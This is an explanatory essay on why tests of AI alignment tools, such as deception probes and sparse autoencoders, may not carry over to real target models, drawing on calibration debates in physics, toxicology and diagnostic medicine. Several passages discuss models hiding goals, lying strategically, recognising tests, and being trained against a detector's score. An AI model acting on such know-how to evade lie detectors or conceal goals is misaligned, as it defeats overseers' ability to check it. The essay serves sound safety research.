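# Validating alignment tools on known answers and trusting them on unknown ones

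## The inference and the terms needed to follow it

Researchers test many tools for making AI systems safe on cases where they already know the right answer, then use them on cases where nobody does. One example is a lie detector for language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The detector's developers tell a model to answer some questions truthfully and others falsely, so they know which answers are lies. The detector classifies 95% of these answers correctly. They then ask a second model, which nobody has told to lie, whether it is hiding goals from its developers. The model answers no, and the detector rates the answer as honest.

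Nobody can check that rating. If the developers had another way to find out whether the second model was telling the truth, they would not need the detector. Their confidence rests on the 95%, which they measured on a different model that lied for a different reason.

A *known-answer case* is a test item for which the experimenters already have the right answer. The answer they treat as correct when they score the tool is the *ground truth*. A *target case* is an item of the kind the tool exists for, where no one has the right answer at the time of use. With *s* for the tool's score, the reasoning runs like this:

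1. The tool scores *s* on known-answer cases.
2. Target cases resemble known-answer cases in whatever the tool's success depends on.
3. So the tool will score about *s* on target cases.

The second premise is the *bridging assumption*, which the test does not support. Suppose one lie detector responds to something the model computes whenever it asserts what it takes to be false, while another responds to traces of the instruction to lie, which is present in every dishonest test case and absent from every honest one. Both score 95%. On a model that lies without being instructed to, the first detector still works, but the second does no better than chance. A larger test of the same kind would not distinguish them. Increasing the number of cases from 200 to 20,000 would reduce the margin of error on the 95% from about three percentage points to about a third of a point, but the added precision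 applies only to premise 1.

The bridging assumption can hold even when target cases differ from known-answer cases in some ways. A detector of the first kind could be validated on questions about geography and still work on questions about chemistry. But researchers often do not know what their tool's success depends on, so they cannot say which differences are harmless.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, lay out a similar structure for arguing a claim that a developer might want to make about a real model. One example is the claim that there is less than a 5% probability that the model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control. They reduce the claim to measured quantities, such as the share of lies a detector misses, and assumptions about how those quantities carry over to deployment. They do not expect that anyone can yet make the argument with high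 confidence.

Even premise 1 depends on the ground truth being correct. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. A model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex. In either case the statement isn't a lie, so a detector is right not to flag it, but the test will count that as an error.

The conclusion may still be true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, allow that detectors trained on simple cases may turn out to work on serious ones, as has happened in other parts of machine learning. They object that nobody can currently test whether the detectors do, and a developer considering pausing a deployment because of a detector's reading needs some evidence, from a source other than the score, that the reading means anything.

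### Why alignment research depends on the inference

Most machine learning developers can eventually find out whether their systems work. A company that releases a spam filter hears from users when it fails, and a developer who wants a model to be better at mathematics can test it on a standard set of problems, change the training and test it again. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, has no safe way to get this kind of feedback. Researchers could directly observe whether an advanced system takes harmful actions only by deploying it where it could take them. They therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how well it applies to the advanced system.

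Honesty is hard to measure because it depends on what a model believes, and models with different beliefs can say the same thing. Hidden goals are even harder to measure for the same reason, since a model waiting for an opportunity to act on one may behave just like a model that has none. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve some outcome. To evaluate a detector for it, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks them.

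*Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people or weak models judge work they could not judge unaided. Almost by definition, researchers cannot directly measure the quality of work that humans cannot check. To confirm that a method judges such work correctly, they would already need to know the right answers.

The system may also react to being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. If a model lies more clumsily when it recognises a test, known-answer cases differ from target cases in the very feature a lie detector depends on, however carefully the experimenters labelled the data.

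### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units connected to each other. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. In the first and largest stage of training, called pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text.

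Pre-training produces a model that continues text, which is different from answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A purely pre-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, senators, a gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, a model with further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

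The further training is called *fine-tuning*. Developers train an existing model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model examples of the responses they want, and it learns to predict those responses token by token. Developers use this method to teach a chatbot to answer questions, and researchers also use it to give a model a bad habit on purpose.

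Another kind of fine-tuning uses a *reward model*, a model that scores outputs. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model then learns to give each response a single number, so that the preferred response tends to get the higher one. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, turns the difference between two scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ into the probability that a person prefers A:

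$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives about 73%, and with equal scores it gives 50%. Once the reward model is ready, another model, the *policy*, generates responses. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Responses are *on-policy* if the model under study generated them.

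A reward model also goes through the two stages. Its known-answer cases are comparisons that people have labelled, and its target cases are the outputs the policy produces during training. Those outputs keep changing as the policy learns, partly in response to the reward model's mistakes. The reward signal is, as Lambert puts it, at best a proxy for the real objective, so developers have to limit how hard they optimise against it.

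### Activations and probes

As a network processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the network's *activations*. They often carry information about the text, though nobody designed them to be readable. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect one property from them.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how to build one. The researchers collect texts with a yes-or-no label, run each text through the language model, and record the activations at one layer near the middle. The simplest probe has one weight for each number in an activation list. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products, and averages over the tokens. For a text of $n$ tokens with activation lists $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a list of weights $w$,

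$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Training finds the $w$ that makes scores high for texts with a "yes" label and low for the others. In use, a score above some threshold sets off an alarm. Running a probe takes very little extra computation because the language model computes the activations anyway. Google DeepMind already uses probes of this general kind in its Gemini models to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks.

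For a lie detector, the label is "lie" or "not a lie", and experimenters need a way to produce examples of both. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) shows a common method. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, another tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person, and the same words about the blue whale follow each prompt. This design is attractive because a probe cannot succeed by detecting suspicious vocabulary when the words are identical. The probe might instead detect an intention to deceive, or it might detect that someone has asked the model to pretend.

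### Held-out tests and AUROC

A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples by relying on patterns that occur in them only by chance. Researchers therefore fit the probe on a training set, choose settings such as the threshold on a validation set, and measure its performance on a *held-out test set* that they did not use in either earlier step.

A good held-out score shows that the probe has learned more than its training examples. If the test set comes from the same pool as the training set, the score doesn't show how well the probe will work under a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a tool was trained or tested on and the data people later use it on. Going from short prompts to long ones is a distribution shift, and so is going from one sort of lie to another. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a probe trained on lies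 that the prompt asks for. It also describes a different sort of lie, in which a model denies knowing the answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose.

The most common metric for a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1.0.

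Suppose a detector scores three lies at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest answers at 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each lie with each honest answer gives twelve pairs. The lie at 0.9 scores higher than all four honest answers, and the lies at 0.7 and 0.4 each score higher than all but the one at 0.8. The lie therefore scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

AUROC measures only ranking, but a detector in use also needs a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this detector catches two of the three lies and wrongly flags one of the four honest answers. If every score were 0.5 lower on a new model, the ranking would be unchanged and the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the highest score would be 0.4 and the detector would flag nothing.

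AUROC also doesn't reflect how common lies are. Lies often make up half of a test set but may be rare in real use. A detector might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 1% of honest answers. If it checks 10,000 answers, ten of which are lies, it catches nine lies and wrongly flags about 100 honest answers, so only about one in twelve flagged answers is a lie.

### Where known answers come from

Experimenters can plant the answer themselves, as with the sentence of instruction in the prompts about the blue whale. A researcher testing a tool that finds the components of a signal can build artificial data from chosen components and check whether the tool recovers them. A more elaborate method is the *model organism*, a model trained to have a particular unwanted or odd behaviour so that people can test tools on it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026)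 describes the two usual ways to make one, which are to fine-tune a model on conversations that display the behaviour or on invented documents that describe it. The paper's organisms include one with eight false beliefs about baking cakes and one that brings up submarines whenever the subject is military.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) requires that a model organism show its planted behaviour reliably and keep the general abilities of the model it started from, because a damaged model is a poor guide to how capable, ordinarily trained models behave. A planted behaviour may also lack whatever makes a behaviour hard to find when it arises on its own. Szablewski and colleagues found that how easy a behaviour is to find depends strongly on the training method.

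Another way is to withhold an answer that somebody has. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that an expert can judge easily and a non-expert cannot. The non-expert judges with the help of an oversight method, and the experimenters compare those judgments with the expert's, which serve as ground truth. This may leave out cases where the expert would also be wrong.

Easier questions of the same kind are a third source. People can check a model's work on these and hope that what they learn also holds for problems too hard for them to check. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the easier task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Easier questions may leave out what makes the real ones hard. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, a model could become excellent at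 predicting their results while learning little about honesty.

Finally, experimenters can wait until the answer is known, as with a forecast that can be checked once the event happens. They can avoid the delay by using finished research whose results appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training data ends), because people know the results but the model still has to work them out. Waiting may not work for questions that are never settled, or for questions such as whether a powerful model has a hidden goal, where people could learn the answer from the very harm that the tool was supposed to prevent.

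## What would justify the step from known to unknown cases

Long before anyone built a lie detector for language models, physicists and toxicologists had to reason from cases they could check to cases they couldn't. A physicist with a new kind of instrument may be looking for a signal that nobody has measured, and a toxicologist can't give people a suspected carcinogen to find out whether it causes cancer.

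### Calibration and the experimenter's regress

In 1969, Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space that general relativity predicts. His detector was a large aluminium bar with crystals that turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. Weber reported about seven peaks a day, more than cosmological theories could easily accommodate. Six other experiments then found no waves. Weber criticised all six, and some of his critics found fault with five of them.

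Harry Collins, a sociologist who interviewed the physicists, argued that the experiments could not settle the dispute on their own. Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, quotes the central passage from his book *Changing Order* (1985). To find out whether detectable waves reach the Earth, physicists have to build a good detector and look. But they can tell that a detector is good only by whether it gives the correct result, which depends on whether detectable waves reach the Earth. Collins called this the *experimenter's regress*.

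The regress does not arise when people can recognise success in some other way. Collins also studied a physicist who struggled to build two copies of a laser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* recount that Collins accepted that nobody ever doubted whether the laser was working, because a working one could vaporise concrete. Weber's colleagues had no such sign, and when Collins asked how they judged each other's experiments, they mentioned the prestige of a researcher's university, past failures and even nationality. In his account, the dispute ended around 1975, after one physicist published a forthright negative reading of results that Collins considers essentially ambiguous, and others followed.

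Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of physics, thinks the physicists had better reasons than that. His main reply is *calibration*, checking an instrument on a known signal before trusting it on an unknown one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), he gives the example of a new spectrometer, which measures the wavelengths in light. If it correctly shows the Balmer series, a familiar pattern of lines from hydrogen, physicists have more reason to believe its readings for a substance nobody has analysed.

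Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by feeding pulses of known energy into the bars. Their own method of analysis detected the pulses, but Weber's did not. They exchanged data and programs, and tried Weber's method on their own data without finding any waves. Weber's analysis had a programming error that created false coincidences between his two detectors. He had even reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart. Franklin concludes that physicists made a reasoned judgement when they rejected Weber's results.

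Collins replied that calibration works only if there is, in a phrase that Feiten quotes, "near identity of effect between the surrogate signal and the unknown signal". Physicists rarely notice this assumption because it is usually trivial, but here they had grounds to question it. The critics' electrostatic pulse pushed on one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave would act on all of it. One researcher tried to imitate a gravitational wave more closely by using the gravity of a small rotating bar. Collins thinks that Weber could have defended his results for longer if he had rejected the electrostatic calibration.

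Weber suggested that real waves might arrive in longer pulses than people expected, which his method would detect more efficiently. The critics searched for longer pulses and found none, which was a good response because it tested a specific way the known signal might differ from the unknown one. Franklin also grants that the case was unusual. In most physics experiments, he writes, the known signal is clearly adequate, and where it is questionable, physicists put considerable effort into showing that it is adequate. Collins denies ever having argued that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. He and Franklin still disagree about how the dispute ended, but both accept that a calibration is only as good as the likeness between the two signals. The bridging assumption is that the signals are alike. In testing a lie detector, an instructed lie serves as the known signal,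 as the electrostatic pulse did in testing Weber's bar.

Calibration also requires researchers to be right about the known signal. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, separates this problem from the experimenter's regress. Calibration breaks that regress because researchers test their instrument on something they learned about independently. But they learned about it with other instruments, which someone had to calibrate on other known signals, and so on. In practice, scientists stop at assumptions they accept tentatively and correct if later results conflict with them.

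Experimenters sometimes stop improving an instrument at the wrong point. In the 1660s Christiaan Huygens built an air pump and put a tube of water inside its glass chamber. He expected the water to drop as the pump removed the surrounding air, but water he had first purged of dissolved air stayed up. Huygens came to treat this as a mark of a good pump. Robert Boyle, who had built the original pump, thought it showed that Huygens's pump had not removed enough air. In a modern repetition that Boyd describes, the purged water did fall, but only at a much lower pressure than ordinary water needed. Seventeenth-century pumps probably could not reach that pressure, and if so, a pump good enough to reach it would have failed Huygens's test.

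Physicists have since detected gravitational waves with far more sensitive instruments than Weber's, and the waves can now serve as known signals. ANU's *How black hole mergers are helping scientists* (2026) reports that an international team used two exceptionally strong ones to measure and correct the calibration of the detectors that recorded them. LIGO's *Astrophysical calibration using two exceptional black hole mergers* explains that the correction was especially important for one of the two, because the detector's uncertainty was largely unknown and changing with time. Physicists could do this because they had learned a great deal about gravitational waves. Researchers who study strategic deception in language models are closer to Weber's position, since they have few examples they can label with confidence.

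### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel studied a similar difficulty in biology and social science, which he calls the *extrapolator's circle*. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, explains the problem. Biologists often study a substance in rats to learn what it does to people. Before they can apply a result to people, they need to know that rats and people are alike in the respects that matter. But if they already knew how the substance affects people, they wouldn't need the rats.

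One way to avoid the circle is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott points out that this would, oddly, make extrapolation easier to justify when researchers know less about the two systems, because they could name fewer differences between them. The rule also gives no guidance once somebody finds a difference.

Steel's own solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers divide the process from cause to effect into stages, then compare the two systems at the stages where they are most likely to differ. They do not need to observe every stage in the target. If any difference between the systems at earlier stages would have to show up at a later one, they can compare the later one alone.

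His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice. People with more exposure get more cancer, but that correlation could have another cause, and an experiment on people would be unethical. Researchers therefore needed to know whether people respond to aflatoxins more like rats or more like mice.

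Researchers compared how mice, rats and humans process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, but rats and humans did not. In rat liver cells, the product of this metabolism attached to DNA, and those cells had unusually high rates of a particular mutation. The researchers found the same kind of mutation when they exposed human cells in a dish. They concluded that the rat was a better guide to the effects on humans than the mouse.

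The comparison was imperfect because, as Trott notes, it set human cells in a dish against cells in living rats, so some of the differences in strength might come from the dish. Researchers still gained a reason to choose between two animals that had produced opposite results, without running the forbidden experiment. Toxicologists have worked in a similar way. Sutter (1995) describes going through a mechanism step by step to check whether species share each step.

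Researchers could partly check whether a lie detector will work on a target model by asking the model simple sums, finding some that it reliably gets right, and looking at its activations when it gives a wrong answer to one of them. If the signal that the detector reads is absent, they have found a difference from the cases where the detector was validated, before relying on it to detect hidden goals. If the signal is present, they have still compared only one stage, because nobody can check the target model's whole chain from a false statement to a correct alarm. The model might also handle lies about its goals in another way.

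This works only if researchers know roughly where to look. Toxicologists had good reason to suspect metabolism, because it often determines whether a compound causes cancer. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, have less evidence to guide them. Mechanistic Validity's *External Validity*, a 2026 specification for such research, treats a finding on one set of prompts as a local result. It calls for testing at least two variations of the prompt and another model from the same family, and accepting no more than a 30% loss in the size of the effect. To claim that a mechanism also exists in a different family, researchers should decide in advance what would count as a match. These tests widen the range of known cases, but they don't cover cases where nobody can measure the effect.

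Steel also discusses interventions that alter the system they were meant to improve. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year, and at first nearly everyone benefited. With two crops, landowners needed to harvest quickly, so they began to rent machines instead of hiring poorer villagers. The earlier understanding of the village economy had been correct, but it was a poor guide once the project had changed that economy. Developers who act on a tool's readings can likewise change the models they want it to read.

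### A bound on the error in a new setting

Learning theory states the problem as an inequality. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, consider a classifier that learns from examples in one setting, the source, and then has to work in another, the target. Here the source is the distribution of known-answer cases, $S$, and the target is the distribution of target cases, $T$. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers under consideration, such as all probes of a certain kind. For every classifier $h$ in the set,

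$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The term on the left, $\epsilon_T(h)$, is the share of target cases the classifier gets wrong, which is what researchers want to know. The term $\epsilon_S(h)$ is its error rate on known-answer cases.

The middle term on the right measures the divergence between the two settings. Take any two classifiers in the set and find how often they disagree with each other on source cases and on target cases. The term is the largest difference between those two rates that any pair can produce:

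$$\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| P_S[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - P_T[h(x) \ne h'(x)] \right|$$

The last term, $\lambda$, is the error of the best joint classifier. It is the lowest total that any single classifier in the set can achieve when its source error and target error are added together:

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left[ \epsilon_S(h') + \epsilon_T(h') \right]$$

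The proof compares $h$ with the best joint classifier, $h^*$. If $h$ is wrong on a target case, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus the divergence term. They can disagree on a source case only if at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

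Researchers can estimate the source error from labelled known-answer cases. They can estimate the divergence without target labels, because counting disagreements between two classifiers does not require knowing which is right. Using a finite sample adds an error that shrinks as the sample grows. In practice, people often train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and treat its success as a sign that the settings diverge. But $\lambda$ includes an error on the target, and researchers cannot estimate that error without the missing answers.

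A simplified version of the earlier lie detector example shows what each term does. Suppose the set contains only a belief detector, which tracks what the model takes to be false, and an instruction detector, which tracks the instruction to lie. In the test, every lie follows an instruction, and both detectors are perfect. In the target, nobody instructs the model to lie, but half of its answers are lies. The belief detector flags those lies and the instruction detector flags nothing, so they disagree on half of the cases and the divergence term is 0.5. $\lambda$ is zero because the belief detector makes no errors in either setting. The bound on the target error is therefore 0.5 for both detectors, although the instruction detector is wrong half the time and the belief detector is never wrong.

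The researchers could have found the 0.5 without labels by running both detectors on the target model's answers. They would then have known that at least one detector had a problem, but not which one.

Suppose instead that the signal the belief detector reads has a different cause in the target model and is unrelated to lying. The detector flags exactly as many answers as before, and the two detectors still disagree on half of the cases. But both detectors are now wrong half the time, so $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the bound rises to 1, which rules nothing out. No amount of unlabelled data would distinguish this situation from the previous one. Assuming a small $\lambda$ is a mathematical form of the bridging assumption, and researchers have to argue for it from what they know about the tool and the target.

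### Treating requirements as a sample

One response is to make the tests more like a random sample of what developers care about. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, mention a cow detector trained and tested on photographs of cows in grassy fields. It may rely on the grass and miss a cow on sand, and testing it on more photographs of fields won't reveal this. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose randomly sampling the requirements as well as the examples for each one.

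In this framework, a requirement has three parts. A loss function scores the model from 0 to 1 on each example, with higher scores being worse. A distribution determines which examples occur, and a threshold $\tau$ sets the highest acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might concern how closely the car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another how often it collides in hazardous situations. Once the car imitates people well enough to meet the first requirement, further improvement does not count, so it cannot make up for collisions.

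Developers train on some requirements and hope that the model also meets others from the same population. Write $r_t(h)$ for the average loss of model $h$ on requirement $t$. For any collection of requirements $\mathcal{Q}$, the risk is the average squared amount by which the model exceeds its thresholds:

$$R(h;\mathcal{Q}) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{Q}}\left[\max(r_t(h) - \tau_t,\, 0)^2\right]$$

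With $\mathcal{T}$ for the whole population and $\mathcal{T}_{tr}$ for the training requirements, the *mis-alignment gap* is the difference between the two risks:

$$G(h) = R(h;\mathcal{T}) - R(h;\mathcal{T}_{tr})$$

If the gap is large and positive, the model meets the requirements it trained on much better than requirements in general. A small gap is reassuring only if the training risk is also small, because a model that fails everywhere has a small gap too.

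Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that to estimate the gap to within $\epsilon$, developers need a number of fresh requirements proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. In the worst case no method can do better, even if developers know the model's exact score on every requirement they draw. Testing more examples of the same few requirements therefore cannot replace drawing new ones.

A simpler test only accepts or rejects the model. Suppose developers draw 120 new requirements at random, try 35 new examples of each, and accept the model only if it stays within the threshold on all 120. Call a model bad if it exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 5% of the population. When a requirement is violated this badly, 35 examples reveal the violation at least half the time. Each draw therefore has at least a 2.5% chance of revealing a violation, and a bad model passes all 120 with probability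 at most $0.975^{120}$, or about 4.8%. This result holds for any model, however complicated, and the test requires 4,200 examples.

The guarantee holds only if developers fix the model before testing it and make each draw fresh and independent, from a population that does not change. If they use the results to modify the model or to choose between several models, they need new draws or an analysis that accounts for this. An AI system that invents new requirements in response to the model's failures may find more problems than random draws would, but the theorems don't cover requirements chosen this way, so developers would again need new draws or an adjusted analysis.

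The population also has to represent what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to construct such a population, and warn that a large collection of near-duplicates can omit something important. They also leave open when success on the training requirements will extend to new ones, though developers can use their validation theorems to determine whether it did.

Developers can include a requirement in this kind of test only if they can compute the loss, which is a further difficulty for tools that have to work where nobody knows the answer. They can't compute it for "the model has no hidden goals", so they would have to substitute something they can score, such as answers to an honesty test. The sample then supports a conclusion about the population of scorable requirements, and extending that conclusion to other requirements takes another bridging assumption.

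### Rare lies and unrepresentative patients

Even when a detector's error rates carry over perfectly to the target, most of its alarms may be false, as in the earlier example where ten answers in 10,000 were lies. Suppose a detector catches 95% of lies and flags 5% of honest answers. In a balanced test, with equal numbers of each, 95% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share $p$ of answers are lies,

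$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

If one answer in 10,000 is a lie, a million answers contain 100 lies and 999,900 honest answers. The detector catches 95 of the lies and wrongly flags about 49,995 honest answers, so only about 0.2% of its roughly 50,090 alarms are correct.

A flagged answer is still about 19 times as likely to be a lie as an answer picked at random. A developer with enough reviewers might find the alarms useful as a first filter, if the reviewers had some other way to recognise a lie. But one alarm is not enough reason to stop a deployment. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest answer in 10,500. Showing with 95% confidence that it met this limit would take about 31,500 honest answers with no false alarms.

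This calculation assumes that the detector still catches 95% of lies in use. Doctors have found that such rates also change. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, asked why so many diagnostic tests had disappointed doctors after a promising start. One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that researchers had linked to bowel cancer. They argued that a test can get falsely high scores if the study does not include a broad enough range of sick and healthy people, a problem now called *spectrum bias*. People with advanced cancer are easy to tell from people in perfect health, but doctors need help with early cancers and with patients whose symptoms come from some other disease.

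Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues (1992) found that the accuracy of a dipstick test for urinary tract infections varied with the patients tested. The test caught 92% of infections among patients whose symptoms made an infection likely, but only 56% among the other patients. It wrongly flagged 58% of uninfected patients in the first group and 22% in the second. The dipstick and the laboratory standard were the same for everyone, so a single figure for the test's accuracy would have described neither group well.

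Blatant lies told on instruction and plain statements of fact may be easy cases for a lie detector, as advanced cancers and healthy volunteers are for a cancer test. A more realistic evaluation would include evasive answers and honest mistakes. Balancing or reweighting lies and honest answers can correct for how common lies are, but it can't make up for kinds of lie that the evaluation left out.

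### Four conditions

A score on known-answer cases supports a claim about target cases only to the extent that four conditions hold.

1. The labels are right. Whoever assigns them should do so without looking at the tool's output. Ransohoff and Feinstein found that diagnostic tests could look better than they were when doctors did not establish the true diagnosis independently of the test result.

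2. The known-answer cases resemble the target cases in what the tool uses. This is the bridging assumption. A model with a new reason to lie may break it even on a familiar topic.

3. Nobody has selected or trained anything against the tool's score. Selection alone can mislead. If researchers try 20 useless detectors on 100 balanced cases, the best will typically get about 59% right by luck. Training a model against the score can do more damage, because the model may learn to produce exactly the cases that the tool gets wrong.

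4. Someone would notice a failure. A broken laser leaves the concrete intact, whereas a lie detector that has stopped working may simply keep rating answers as honest.

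## Sparse autoencoders tested on planted features

Neuroscientists who analyse brain recordings usually have no independent way to check their conclusions. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers already understand completely. Hobbyists had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and record everything it did. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

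They first disabled one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game. A reader could wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong, but each transistor only helps with some simple operation, such as addition. The activity of other transistors tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it. A method for inferring which parts of the chip influence each other found some real influences and missed others.

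Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains are very different from processors, but many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has only one type of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and experimenters can measure all of it. Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the methods to reveal more about brains, and recommend testing methods on well-understood artificial systems first. Interpretability researchers have begun to do this with one of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder.

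### What a sparse autoencoder does

A probe detects a property that its developers chose in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to find which properties a model represents without naming them first. SAEs rely on the hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many of the numbers in an activation list. Researchers suspect this because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A list of $n$ numbers has room for far more than $n$ directions if they may overlap slightly, and the overlaps cause little confusion as long as only a few concepts are active at once. Researchers call these directions *features*. When a model represents more features than there are numbers in the list, they call it *superposition*.

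An SAE takes an activation list $x$ and tries to rebuild it from a few ingredients. First, an encoder computes a new, longer list $z$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each number in $z$ is a *latent*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches many latents off. Then a decoder, which has one direction $d_j$ for each latent, multiplies each direction by the value of its latent and adds up the results:

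$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j} z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right]$$

The first term is the squared difference between the original activations and the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, which pushes the SAE to use few of them, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Newer designs limit the latents in other ways. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each token, BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold that a latent must exceed. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller sets of latents inside larger ones and train each set to reconstruct the activations on its own.

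After training, researchers look at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and label it accordingly, for example "legal terminology". They hope that the decoder's directions are the features the language model uses. The loss directly rewards only accurate reconstruction from few latents, and researchers assume that finding those features is the way to achieve it.

Researchers would need a list of the model's real features to test the assumption, but a language model learns its features in training and nobody records them. People can label a text as French without knowing whether the model represents French as one direction, several, or some other way. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites this missing ground truth as one reason we lack evidence that SAE interpretations are valid.

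### Planting the features

Synthetic data supplies the missing list. Researchers choose the feature directions themselves, mix a few at a time to produce artificial activations, and train an SAE on the mixtures without showing it the directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a standard dataset of this kind, SynthSAEBench-16k, which has 16,384 planted directions in a space of 768 dimensions. Each artificial activation is a sum

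$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i d_i + b$$

where $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant offset. Only about 34 features are active in a typical activation, and some are much more common than others. To imitate the way concepts depend on each other, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arranged 10,880 of the features in trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, as a golden retriever has to be a dog, and features with the same parent exclude each other, as no animal is both a dog and a bird. The planted features themselves have no meaning.

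The *matching score*, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the mean correlation coefficient or MCC, measures whether an SAE found the right directions. It pairs latents with planted features, one to one, in whatever way gives the highest total similarity, then averages over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of planted features, and $w_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$. All directions have length 1, so a pair scores 1 if its directions lie along the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents. Such an SAE could get a perfect matching score while matching only a quarter of the planted features.

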